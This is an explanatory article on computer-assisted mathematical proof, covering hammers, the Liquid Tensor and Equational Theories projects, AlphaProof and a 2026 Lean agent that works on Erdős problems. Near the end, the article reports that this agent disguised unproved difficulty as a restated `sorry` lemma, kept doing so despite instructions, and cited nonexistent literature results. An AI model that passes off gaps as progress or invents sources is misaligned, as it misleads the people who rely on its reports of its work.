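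EQP relied on a key lemma proved by a person. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, explains that Steve Winker showed in the early 1980s that it's enough to find two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). Winker proved this by hand, with some insight from earlier computer searches. EQP found the rest of the proof by assuming that no such elements exist and deriving a contradiction.

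People also had to limit the search. Two sums can match in a huge number of ways because the order and grouping of their terms don't matter. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example with 1,044,569 ways to match a sum of three terms with a sum of four. One of EQP's heuristics cuts this to 139. The heuristic could in theory make EQP miss proofs, though Hurd says nobody had seen this happen.

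EQP couldn't write out its proof in full detail, so to verify the result, McCune used the proof to guide another prover, Otter, which wrote out a fully detailed version. A program simple enough for people to read then checked that version.

Few open problems were as well suited to search as the Robbins problem, which fits into a few short equations and needs no library or induction. Automatic provers also solved some open problems about quasigroups and loops, but those are similar algebraic structures. Most theorems depend on many layers of definitions and earlier results, and a fairly small number of extra facts can overwhelm a prover. For example, Lagrange's theorem says that the size of a finite group is the size of any subgroup times the number of its cosets. SPASS can prove this when given exactly the 25 facts it needs, but it fails when the standard translation adds 135 formulas about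 types.

### Other assistants and learned selection

Researchers have since built hammers for Mizar, HOL Light, Rocq and other proof assistants. Blanchette and colleagues report that 14 combinations of selectors and provers, running in parallel for 30 seconds, proved about 41% of the 57,897 theorems in Mizar's library with no human help. That figure overstates how much of the proof work hammers can do, because they do best on theorems with short proofs. In a related test, provers given roughly the facts used in the human proofs proved 51% of the theorems, but the human proofs of those theorems made up only about 23% of the total lines of proof.

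Still, a hammer sometimes finds a better proof than a person did. One theorem in the Mizar library has a 534-line proof that repeats the argument for an earlier theorem with small changes. The hammer found a proof that uses only five facts by connecting the two theorems through a symmetry. Choosing known facts is part of the search, but here it also changed the proof strategy.

Learning from existing proofs has improved premise selection. In 2013 Sledgehammer gained a second filter, which selects facts based on which ones helped to prove similar goals. In that year's evaluation, Sledgehammer proved 66% of the goals with the old filter, 63% with the new one and 70% with a combination of both.

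Lean had no general hammer until 2025. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to turn goals and facts into lists of numbers that place a goal close to the facts that help to prove it. The hammer then picks the closest facts. It can also use lemmas the user has just written, which the next proof often depends on. The hammer proved 21% more goals with this selector than with existing ones.

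### Do language models make hammers redundant?

In March 2025, V S asked in *ATP-related tactics VS AI automation*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, whether other kinds of automation were still useful given AI. The researcher Jason Rute replied that AI tools could probably prove more theorems than hammers, but that some of the best systems combined the two and that hammers were more practical to use.

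Language models have improved a lot since then, but people still combine them with hammers. *IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that gets proofs from a language model and, if one fails, tries Sledgehammer before going back to the model. Language models can also improve hammers. In *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers extracted reusable tactics from language models and raised the success rate of CoqHammer, the hammer for Rocq, by 24%.

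Hammers are also useful for cleaning up existing proofs. In *AI and Isabelle*, Paulson finds that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes readable Isabelle proofs but breaks them into needlessly small steps. When Claude translated a 214-line HOL Light proof of Feuerbach's theorem, a result about circles and triangles, the result was nearly 1,500 lines long. Paulson cut it to 900, partly automatically. He thinks people should make machine-written proofs readable instead of trusting them blindly, and he recommends Sledgehammer for repairing and simplifying them.

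Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs*, describes two experiments that suggest different conclusions about how much language models need built-in proof automation. In one, language models formalized 39 sections of a topology textbook in Isabelle. They wrote the statements and proof outlines, left every nontrivial step as `sorry`, and ran Sledgehammer on the gaps in bulk. If Sledgehammer failed, they split the goal into smaller claims. This produced 78,277 lines in 19 working days. In the other, four AI agents added about 150,000 lines in three days in Megalodon, a much less developed proof assistant, and none of them used its built-in automation.

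So language models can manage without a hammer, at least when the alternative is a weak one. Neither experiment compared the same models with and without Sledgehammer, so we don't know how much time it saved. In the Isabelle experiment, the models also came up with the intermediate claims, a job Sledgehammer had left to its users, and people only occasionally stepped in to steer.

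## The Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Equational Theories Project

Hammers work on goals that somebody has already made small enough for them. Breaking a long proof into such goals can take a group years, and the group also has to divide up the goals, keep track of them and fit the results together. Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project, which formalized the proof of the Kepler conjecture, illustrates how much work this involves.

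According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack oranges. Samuel Ferguson and Hales proved it in 1998 with a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code, though the full proof didn't appear until 2006. Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, in January 2003. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the project halfway through, with the text in HOL Light, the inequalities in Coq, and the enumeration of graphs and the linear programming in Isabelle. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished proof, which combines HOL Light and Isabelle. A computer can recheck the main statement from the proof scripts in about five hours, but that statement depends on three large computations that must be checked separately.

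### How a blueprint works

Hales published the human version of the proof as a book subtitled *a blueprint for formal proofs*. Lean users now use "blueprint" more specifically to mean a proof plan in the form of a graph, usually made with Patrick Massot's program leanblueprint. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) describes such graphs and a tool that keeps them in sync with the Lean code.

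Each definition, lemma and theorem is a node with a statement in ordinary mathematical language, the name of its Lean counterpart, and a list of the nodes it uses. Lemmas and theorems usually also have an informal proof. The software draws an arrow for each dependency and colours the nodes by status, for example blue for a lemma whose Lean proof still contains a `sorry` and green for one whose proof is finished.

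A small example is the theorem that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for natural numbers. Suppose the definition of addition is *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1. The theorem then depends on two lemmas:

- 0 + *b* = *b*
- (*a* + 1) + *b* = (*a* + *b*) + 1

Someone can start proving the theorem at once, even if neither lemma has been proved yet. The proof is by induction on *a*. For *a* = 0, both sides equal *b*, by the first lemma and the definition. For *a* + 1, (*a* + 1) + *b* = (*a* + *b*) + 1 = (*b* + *a*) + 1 = *b* + (*a* + 1), by the second lemma, the induction hypothesis and the definition.

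This person needs only the formal statements of the nodes the theorem's proof uses, and doesn't have to know how to prove the lemmas or what the theorem is for. The kernel checks that they have used those statements correctly. Somebody else can prove the lemmas later by any method, and the proof of the theorem will still work.

All of this depends on the statements being right. In a project on the prime number theorem, Terence Tao noticed in the graph that an AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The lemma was valid Lean, but its statement was not the intended one. Zhu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 Pro write a blueprint for a version of Taylor's theorem and gave the gaps to Aristotle, a neural prover, which eventually proved all but three nodes. Some statements used the wrong notion of derivative, which made the lemmas false, so a person corrected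 the statements and proved the rest by hand.

Work can go very quickly when the statements are good. In 2023 Tao organized the formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem. Roughly, if adding the members of a set of strings of 0s and 1s to each other gives few new strings, then a few shifted copies of a subgroup cover the set. Tao posted lists of open tasks on the Lean community's chat server, and volunteers claimed them first come, first served. They spent the first few days working out how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of information, in Lean, and finished the main theorem within weeks. The blueprint was only one reason the project was so much faster than Flyspeck. Flyspeck's proof was far longer and included huge computations, and its participants had to build more of the background themselves.

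### A proof its author wanted checked

In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze had a finished proof that he didn't fully trust. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects that behave better in algebra. For example, the real numbers form one space with their usual notion of closeness and another when every number is isolated from the others. Sending each number to itself gives a continuous map from the isolated version to the usual one. This map matches the numbers one to one, so the usual algebraic tests show no difference between the two spaces, even though they are different. In condensed mathematics, the difference is a nonzero object with only one point.

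Scholze wanted to use condensed mathematics for real functional analysis as well, and this depended on one theorem, which states that certain Ext groups are all zero. Roughly, these groups measure the nontrivial ways to build a larger object out of two given ones, in this case a space of measures and a kind of complete vector space.

In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze posed the formal proof of this theorem as a public challenge. He had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. As far as he knew, study groups on condensed mathematics had all stopped short of it. Being 99.9% sure was not enough, because other mathematicians would use the theorem as a black box and a mistake might never come to light. Scholze also admitted that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments, including a proof of another conjecture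 that convinced some top mathematicians but contained a fatal mistake.

Johan Commelin, a mathematician and Lean user, had the idea of a public challenge. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he was afraid of spending two years on the proof only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze did so in a blog post on 5 December 2020.

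Commelin and Massot turned Scholze's lecture notes into the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023). By June 2021 the volunteers had proved a technical theorem to which the rest of the argument reduces. The main theorem was still a `sorry`, and even stating it properly took new library material. According to the Lean community's progress report, *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Morrison had added a definition of Ext groups to Mathlib, Adam Topaz had proved the facts about sheaves that condensed groups need, and Filippo Nuccio was working on the spaces of measures.

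The volunteers also changed the proof. Scholze's version used a construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution, and the proof that these resolutions exist needs homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The volunteers realized that they needed only two properties of the construction, and that a related construction by Saunders Mac Lane has both. To use it they needed a new lemma, which as far as they knew nobody had published. Avigad's group had also chosen its proof of the prime number theorem to suit the library, but it could pick one from the literature, while the volunteers filling in the blueprint had to work out part of the new proof themselves.

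They completed the proof on 14 July 2022, about nineteen months after the challenge. Commelin and Topaz, who led the project, report in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) that about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part. They quote Scholze as saying that while looking for the proof he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects in my 'RAM'", and that he thought readers would have the same problem. He valued Lean both for confirming the theorem and as an assistant for finding one's way through the "thick jungle" of the proof.

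The verdict depends on a long chain of definitions. As *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) recounts, Commelin warned in a 2022 talk that wrong definitions, whether by accident or malice, could make a proof trivial. The project therefore also published a test suite that lets people check whether the defined objects behave as they should. Passing these tests is evidence that the definitions are right but doesn't prove it, and someone still has to judge whether the tests are good enough.

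### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which studied laws of magmas and had no existing proof to start from. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, and a law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times, and the project aimed to decide all 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications from one to another.

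For example, the law *x* = *x* ◇ ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*) implies *x* = *x* ◇ (*x* ◇ *x*). If we write *s* for *x* ◇ *x*, the first law becomes *x* = *x* ◇ (*s* ◇ *y*). This holds for every *y*, so we can let *y* be (*s* ◇ *s*) ◇ *z*. Then *s* ◇ ((*s* ◇ *s*) ◇ *z*) equals *s*, by the first law applied to *s*. That leaves *x* = *x* ◇ *s*, which is the second law. Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025), in *Equational Theories Project*, print Vampire's proof, which uses the same trick.

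To refute an implication, you need a magma that satisfies the first law and breaks the second. For instance, *x* = *y* ◇ (((*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*) doesn't imply *x* = *x* ◇ *x*. Take the numbers from 0 to 10, with arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 10, and let *x* ◇ *y* be *x* + 7*y*. Working outwards from the innermost brackets of the first law gives:

- *x* ◇ *y* = *x* + 7*y*
- (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *x* = 8*x* + 7*y*
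- ((*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *x*) ◇ *y* = 8*x* + 14*y*, which is the same as 8*x* + 3*y*
- *y* ◇ (8*x* + 3*y*) = 56*x* + 22*y*, which is the same as *x*, because 55 and 22 are multiples of 11

So the first law holds. The second fails, because 1 ◇ 1 is 8.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that 8,178,279 implications are true and 13,855,357 are false, if we also count each law as implying itself. The methods overlap, but applied in order they settled roughly this much:

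| Method | Implications settled |
|---|---|
| Simple rewriting, extended by chaining implications together | About 4 million true ones |
| Automatic provers | Nearly all the other true ones |
| All magmas with two to four elements | 13,632,566 false ones |
| Linear formulas and other general constructions | Most of the remaining 222,791 false ones |
| One-off constructions | Perhaps two dozen false ones |

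The search through small magmas covered about 4.3 billion multiplication tables and took 165 hours of processor time. Of these tables, 524 were enough to refute 98% of the false implications. The paper gives 96.3%, which seems to be the share for tables with at most three elements. With five elements there are about 3 × 10^17 tables, too many to try. The law in the example with 11 numbers has no model with two to six elements, so this search could not refute any implication from it.

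### What was left for people

All the true implications had formal proofs by the ninth day of the project. By 16 October 2024, after three weeks, only 362 implications were still open, and they all turned out to be false. The participants found the last counterexamples on 21 November and finished formalizing them on 14 April 2025.

Some counterexamples have to be infinite. The laws *x* = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ ((*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *y*) and *x* = (*x* ◇ (*x* ◇ *y*)) ◇ *y* are equivalent for finite magmas, so no search through finite tables could find a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. The integers provide an infinite one. Let *x* ◇ *x* be *x*, and for *y* ≠ *x* let *x* ◇ *y* be the integer one step from *x* in the direction away from *y*. If *y* is greater than *x*, then *x* ◇ *y* is *x* − 1, and (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *y* is *x* − 2. One step from *x* − 1 away from *x* − 2 is *x*, so the first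 law holds in this case, and the other cases are similar. The second law fails for *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, because 0 ◇ 1 is −1, 0 ◇ (−1) is 1, and 1 ◇ 1 is 1 instead of 0.

When no formula worked, people often built an infinite table one entry at a time. Suppose we want to show that *x* = *y* ◇ (*y* ◇ (*x* ◇ *y*)) does not imply *x* ◇ (*x* ◇ *x*) = (*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*. We start with a few entries that break the second law. Then we fill each blank with a new element and add any other entry that the first law forces. This fails if *x* ◇ *y* and *z* ◇ *y* are both *w* for different *x* and *z*, because *y* ◇ (*y* ◇ *w*) would have to equal both *x* and *z*. So we need a rule that this never happens. To avoid some awkward cases, Bolan and colleagues also add a rule, not required by the law, that *x* ◇ *y* never equals *y*.

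The participants couldn't fully automate guessing such extra rules, but they could test a guess with automatic provers. If a prover could derive the second law from the first law and the rules so far, including the new one, they discarded the new rule, because no counterexample could obey them all. If the prover failed, the rule was probably safe. People also made many mistakes when checking by hand that a table could always be extended, and both the provers and Lean exposed gaps in these arguments.

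A mathematical observation could also make a slow search much faster. For one refutation, the participants had constructed a magma with 232 elements by theory because their searches had found nothing. Given only the two laws, the finite model finder Mace4 needed more than seven hours to rule out magmas with 11 elements. Someone then noticed that multiplying two different elements on the left by the same square always gives different results. With this fact added, the search took less than five minutes, and with one more consequence of the law it took less than a second. The smallest counterexamples are now known to have 15 elements.

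The hardest implication to refute was from *x* = (*y* ◇ *y*) ◇ ((*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*) to *x* = *x* ◇ ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ (*x* ◇ *x*)). Establishing and formalizing the refutation took several months, and the Lean proof, written by several contributors, has just over 4,000 lines. Finding an argument and formalizing it were often separate jobs. A list of open equations in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* credits Tao with analysing one equation and Daniel Weber with formalizing it, and shows that several of Pace Nielsen's analyses had not yet been formalized.

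Nobody could write the blueprint in advance here, so it had a different role. It recorded the methods people had found, and for the hardest cases they revised it as they formalized. Because more than fifty people contributed, the project also replaced the manually kept task lists of the Freiman–Ruzsa project with scripts that let people claim tasks and ran the checks automatically. The organizers still had to review the definitions and theorem statements themselves.

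Bolan and colleagues think they may have used automatic provers too early in some places and so missed interesting, human-readable proofs. In one case, fortunately, they developed a theory of one law to refute some of its implications before they found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. If they had found the counterexamples first, they would never have developed the theory.

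### What Lean checked

In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, and programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million. Compiling them all as separate Lean theorems would have taken too long. The programs used simple logic, for example that if *A* implies *B* but not *C*, then *B* can't imply *C*. They also used the fact that reversing the order of every product in both laws doesn't affect whether one implies the other. Lean could in principle check these derivations too, but in the published version their correctness depends on ordinary software.

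Contributors wrote Lean versions of Vampire's basic proof steps, and a script translated each proof into those steps, so the project did not have to trust the automatic provers. The project also banned tactics that rely on Lean's compiler and rechecked the proofs with lean4lean, a separately written checker.

None of this helps if a person gives a prover the wrong problem. Participants sometimes meant to write "whenever *y* ◇ *x* = *z* ◇ *x*, we have *y* = *z*", but misplaced a bracket. This changed the condition to *y* ◇ *x* = *z* ◇ *x* holding for all elements at once, which led to false proofs that *x* = *y* ◇ (*x* ◇ ((*y* ◇ *x*) ◇ *y*)) implies *x* = ((*x* ◇ *x*) ◇ *x*) ◇ *x* in finite magmas. Apart from its mirror image, this is the only implication for finite magmas that the project failed to settle, and Bolan and colleagues suspect that it's false.

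### Language models in 2024

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) recalls that the success of large Lean projects like these suggested that mathematics would remain centred on people. The language models of 2024 gave little reason to doubt this. Early in the Equational Theories Project, some participants hoped language models would write many of the proofs, but automatic provers, which Tao calls "good old fashioned AI" in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, did much better. Participants mostly used language models to write code for the project's web tools and to complete lines of Lean. On the hard cases, the models rarely suggested anything people hadn't already thought of.

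In one exception, for the law *x* ◇ *y* = *x* ◇ ((*y* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*), ChatGPT guessed a complete set of rewriting rules that reduce any expression to a standard form. Two expressions are equal under the law exactly when their standard forms are the same, so these rules settled every implication from that law once the participants had formally verified them.

A small neural network, not a language model, learned to predict whether one law implies another. It was right 99.7% of the time after training on 60% of the pairs, and still 99.3% after training on 1%. At 99.7% accuracy, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million implications wrong, with nothing to show which ones. Bolan and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide whether an automatic prover should look for a proof or a counterexample first.

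## AlphaProof and its forerunners

A neural network's guesses can also guide the search for a proof itself, as in programs called neural provers, where a proof assistant checks whatever the search finds. The first of these proposed one tactic at a time, and later ones also proposed a plan for the proof.

### Searching one tactic at a time

Many early neural provers followed GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever introduced in 2020. Its language model reads the current proof state (the open goals and the available assumptions) and suggests the next step. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the search as building a tree of proof states, starting from the theorem. The program repeatedly picks the most promising untried state, gets several suggestions from the model and runs them in the proof assistant. It discards steps that cause errors, and the others lead to new states.

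GPT-f scores a state by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that led to it. Suppose the network gives tactic A a probability of 0.5 and tactic B a probability of 0.3. The search explores the state after A first. If the best next tactic there has a probability of 0.4, the resulting state scores only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This is less than 0.3, so the search goes back and explores the state after B. The original Boyer–Moore prover never backtracked in this way.

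This score measures how likely the steps look, not how close the goal is to being proved. A long proof gets a low score even if every step in it is routine. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) therefore uses two models, one to suggest tactics and one to estimate whether a goal can be proved. The search selects a set of open goals, expands them with new tactics, and passes the new estimates back up to the theorem. If a branch turns out worse than it looked, the search tries other branches in the next round.

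### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

A search like this calls its network so often that the network has to be small. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) called much larger models far fewer times and used them to plan the proof. First, a person or a language model writes an informal proof, the draft. A separate language model, Codex, turns the draft into an Isabelle proof with gaps, the sketch. An automated prover tries eleven standard tactics on each gap, then Sledgehammer.

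"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" includes a proof that 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1 for every real number *a*. The draft completes the square. Since (*a* − 5/28)² is at least 0, multiplying it by 28 gives 28*a*² − 10*a* + 25/28 ≥ 0. The result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. The sketch states each of these inequalities in Isabelle but leaves the prover to supply the reasons.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems from high-school competitions and similar sources, with formal statements that people had already written. On the 244 problems in the test half, the results were:

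| What the prover worked from | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | 20.9% |
| A sketch made without a draft | 34.0% |
| Sketches of drafts by Minerva, a mathematical language model | 38.9% |
| Sketches of a human proof | 39.3% |

Of all 488 problems, the method solved 178 without drafts, 199 with Minerva's drafts and 200 with human proofs as drafts. Human proofs therefore raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points over no drafts, and by less than half a point over machine drafts.

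The comparison, though, is between one human proof and 100 different Minerva drafts for each problem. Codex sketched the human proof 100 times and each draft once. The variety of the machine drafts seems to have made up for their lower quality. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of sketches, human proofs led to 203 solutions and machine drafts to 209.

The later stages may also have been too weak to benefit from a better strategy. Minerva's largest version is better at mathematics than the next largest, yet both led to 199 solutions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that sketching and proving had become the bottleneck. If so, the measured benefit of human strategy was small partly because Codex and Sledgehammer couldn't make full use of it.

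Human proofs can also be too terse. One problem, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), is to show that (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is always in lowest terms. Minerva's draft proves this in small steps. A common divisor of 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 divides their difference, 7*n* + 1, and therefore also 14*n* + 3 − 2(7*n* + 1), which is 1. This draft led to a formal proof, but the human proof did not, perhaps because its gaps were too big for the prover.

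A wrong draft can still lead to a valid formal proof. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong. In 13 of these cases the prover had found the proof mostly without using the draft, and in the other 8 Codex had skipped or corrected the mistakes. Someone who reads the draft to understand the theorem could therefore learn an incorrect argument for it.

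Other researchers took up the approach. In *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a general shift from predicting tactics to declaring subgoals, based on the view that language models are better at planning than at handling fine detail. They add that planning and handling detail depend on each other, because the model must break the proof into smaller pieces when the automatic prover is weaker.

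### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, went back to searching one tactic at a time, but with far more training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how it works. Its network reads a Lean proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. At each state, the search picks the tactic with the highest score, which is roughly

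`score = Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)`

*Q* gets closer to 1 as fewer steps seem to remain, and *P* is the probability the network assigns to the tactic. *N* is the number of tries from this state so far, *n* is how many of them used this tactic, and *c* controls how much the search explores.

For example, let *c* be 1 and suppose the search has made 16 tries, 15 of them with tactic A. If A has *Q* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.8, it scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.8. Tactic B has a lower *Q* of 0.5 and a lower *P* of 0.2, but because it has been tried only once, it scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.9. So the search tries B next.

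If a tactic splits a goal into two subgoals that need 3 and 7 more steps, AlphaProof counts 7 steps, not 10. This encourages it to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. AlphaProof also favours the subgoal that looks hardest, which makes sense because the whole branch is useless if that one fails.

A system that only ever chooses the next tactic can still find a proof's whole strategy, because a single tactic can contain it. Hubert and colleagues illustrate AlphaProof with the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which takes *p* to be the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. This is the main idea in Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, and for AlphaProof it is one tactic among many.

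The network first learned from ordinary text and code, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib. It then improved through reinforcement learning, attempting proofs and learning from the ones that worked. This required a large supply of theorems, whereas a program learning a board game can start every game from the same position. People had formalized far too few theorems, so the team used autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. A version of Google's language model Gemini turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, often translating the same problem in several ways.

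Many of these translations were wrong. In a test on 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60% right on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof could still practise on the wrong translations. For example, if "for every *n* there is a prime greater than *n*" is translated as "there is a prime greater than every *n*", the new statement is false, and AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. The training system chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove a statement, and it favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others.

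The learning took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Producing the 80 million statements took more, about 100,000 TPU days. The trained network then needed much less search. With only 300 search steps per problem, it solved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems, which early versions couldn't match with vastly more steps.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem at hand. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and promising variants become the starting point for further ones. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements for a single problem. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on them, along with the original, until it solves the original or runs out of time. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam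 competition for North American undergraduates that they had kept out of the formal training data:

| Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and in number theory, but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

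### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems had reached silver-medal level at that year's IMO. AlphaProof worked on five of the six problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry problem.

People wrote the Lean statements. The team had consulted the judges, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were in Lean. P5, a combinatorics problem, was so hard to state in Lean that the experts failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the machine translator correctly formalized P1, P2 and P6, the same three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

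Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. P1, for example, asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, *n* divides the sum of ⌊α⌋, ⌊2α⌋ and so on up to ⌊*n*α⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The answer is the even integers. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these four problems, and AlphaProof tried to refute them. "All integers" would be easy to refute, because for α = 1 and *n* = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. With ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers to P1 and 98% of those to P2, but only 7% of those to P6.

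AlphaProof then proved P1, P2 and P6 after training for two to three days on variants of each problem, far longer than contestants have. Only five contestants solved P6. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution, the total was 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. So for three problems, people wrote the statement, one system proposed the answer, and another found both the strategy and the steps of the proof.

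### Formal proof search on open problems

Contest problems have known solutions, and organisers choose them because they can be solved in a few hours. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports on a system that worked on hundreds of open problems. Many of them came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, whose problems, over a thousand in all, are now collected in an online catalogue.

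The simplest agent is a loop around the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model receives a Lean file with the theorem and a `sorry`, edits the proof, and gets Lean's error messages after each edit. If gaps remain when it stops, it adds a comment with lessons from the attempt, and the next round starts from that file. Several copies run in parallel without sharing information.

The full agent also keeps a collection of unfinished proofs and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. Lean can confirm that an unfinished proof compiles, but not that its approach will work. A cheaper model therefore ranks the unfinished proofs, in groups of up to seven, by how clear, plausible and new they look. These rankings determine a chess-style rating for each proof, and the agent mostly continues from highly rated ones.

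The full agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes what the team spent on the 344 failures, which it calls a significant investment. The nine are separate Lean statements from seven numbered problems, and one is a variant that Erdős never posed. Two had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

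Problem 125, one of the nine, is a good example of the mathematics. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and *B* the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Every number up to 61 is the sum of a member of *A* and a member of *B*. The numbers 62 and 63 are not, because the largest members of *A* and *B* below 64 are 40 and 21, which add up to 61, and the next members are 81 and 64.

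The largest member of *A* below a power of 3 is only about half that power, and the largest member of *B* below a power of 4 is only about a third of that power. When a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both close to some number *X*, the sums of members below *X* stop at about 5*X*/6, leaving a gap before *X*. The agent used such near-coincidences in an inductive argument to prove that the share of numbers that are sums gets as close to zero as you like at some points.

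The team then gave the nine solved problems to the simpler agents. The basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search on its own, without the training on variants, solved none, and neither did the basic agent with smaller models. So most of the ability came from the large language model and Lean's feedback, not from the elaborate search. However, the test included only problems the full agent had already solved, so nobody knows how the basic agent would have done on the other 344.

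Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at highly rated attempts that failed. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked it `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. It also left gaps for results that it claimed were in the literature but that didn't exist. A human reviewer might have missed these in a long informal proof, but in Lean each one remains a visible gap.

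*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that experts graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems from an earlier Google DeepMind project, which worked in ordinary language, and found only 13 (6.5%) meaningfully correct. If the proofs had been formal, the experts would have had to check only the statements.

### Who wrote the statements

The Erdős statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of conjectures in Lean. After each solution, experts on the team checked whether the statement matched the original problem. In two cases the original wording was ambiguous. Problems 125 and 741(i) ask about the "density" of a set, and the agent had found proofs for natural density, the limit of the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to the set. For some sets this limit does not exist. Problem 125 was then amended to use lower density, the smallest value the share keeps coming close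 to as *N* grows, and 741(i) to use upper density, the largest such value. The agent solved the amended versions too.

Gemini wrote the formal versions of the OEIS conjectures. To guard against misformalization, where a formal statement doesn't mean what people take it to mean, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition of each sequence gave the right first few terms. People also reviewed the results by hand, and the 44 are the ones they found to be correctly formalized and new. The check on the first terms covers only the definition of the sequence, so a translation could get every term right and still misstate the conjecture.

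A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green went wrong in another way. It asks whether two families of functions are the same, and the agent settled the question for real-valued functions. The theorem and its proof were correct, but Green had meant complex-valued functions, and only he could say that the agent had answered the wrong question. The agent couldn't solve the complex version directly, but numerical calculations suggested a counterexample. The team stated in Lean that it was a counterexample, and the agent proved the statement.

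Sometimes the machine supplied part of the statement to be proved. For a problem in optimization, the team let the agent change an algorithm's schedule, and the agent found a new schedule and proved a better guarantee for it. The agent also proved a 1996 conjecture about graphs that had been generated by a computer program, Graffiti.

### General coding agents

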